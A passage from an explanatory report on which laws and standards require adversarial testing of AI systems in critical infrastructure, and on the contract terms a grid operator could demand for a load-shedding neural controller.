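| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Requires testing and suitable measures against adversarial examples, but does not prescribe adversarial tests by name |
| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft in May 2026 | Contains clauses on adversarial and red-team testing |
| EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Requires security testing and resistance to attacks |
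| Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC | No | Recommends red teaming in one example |

### What buyers can demand

A buyer can require more in a contract than the law does. Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger developed a free procurement guide to help buyers choose secure products. It contains questions for interviews and tenders, grouped by subject, such as privacy, auditing, and control over source code, data and models. In one group, buyers ask whether the source code is available and whether they can reproduce the compiled program from it.

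The answers help a buyer judge whether security shaped the product, how the vendor handles updates and control of the model, and whether anyone at the company can answer such questions competently. If a vendor cannot say who may change the model's weights, for example, the buyer can reject it before spending money on tests. Kieseberg and colleagues caution that buyers cannot use the guide to determine whether a system is safe or whether AI is the right solution.

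For the load-shedding network, the operator could turn the lessons of testing into conditions of purchase:

- A separate copy of the controller for testing, with permission to attack it and publish or share the findings.
- Access to the weights, or an interface that lets testers calculate gradients and run verification tools without copying them.
- The range of every reading in the training data, and a list of the faults and seasons that the data cover.
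- Notice before any update, a digital fingerprint of each version, and time to repeat the tests.
- A documented way to cut off the network's orders and continue with a conventional controller.

ETSI's standard supports some of these demands. It requires developers to supply fingerprints for the model components they release and recommends that they share test findings with operators. It does not require them to share the weights, so an operator that needs the weights for white-box tests or formal proofs has to negotiate for access.
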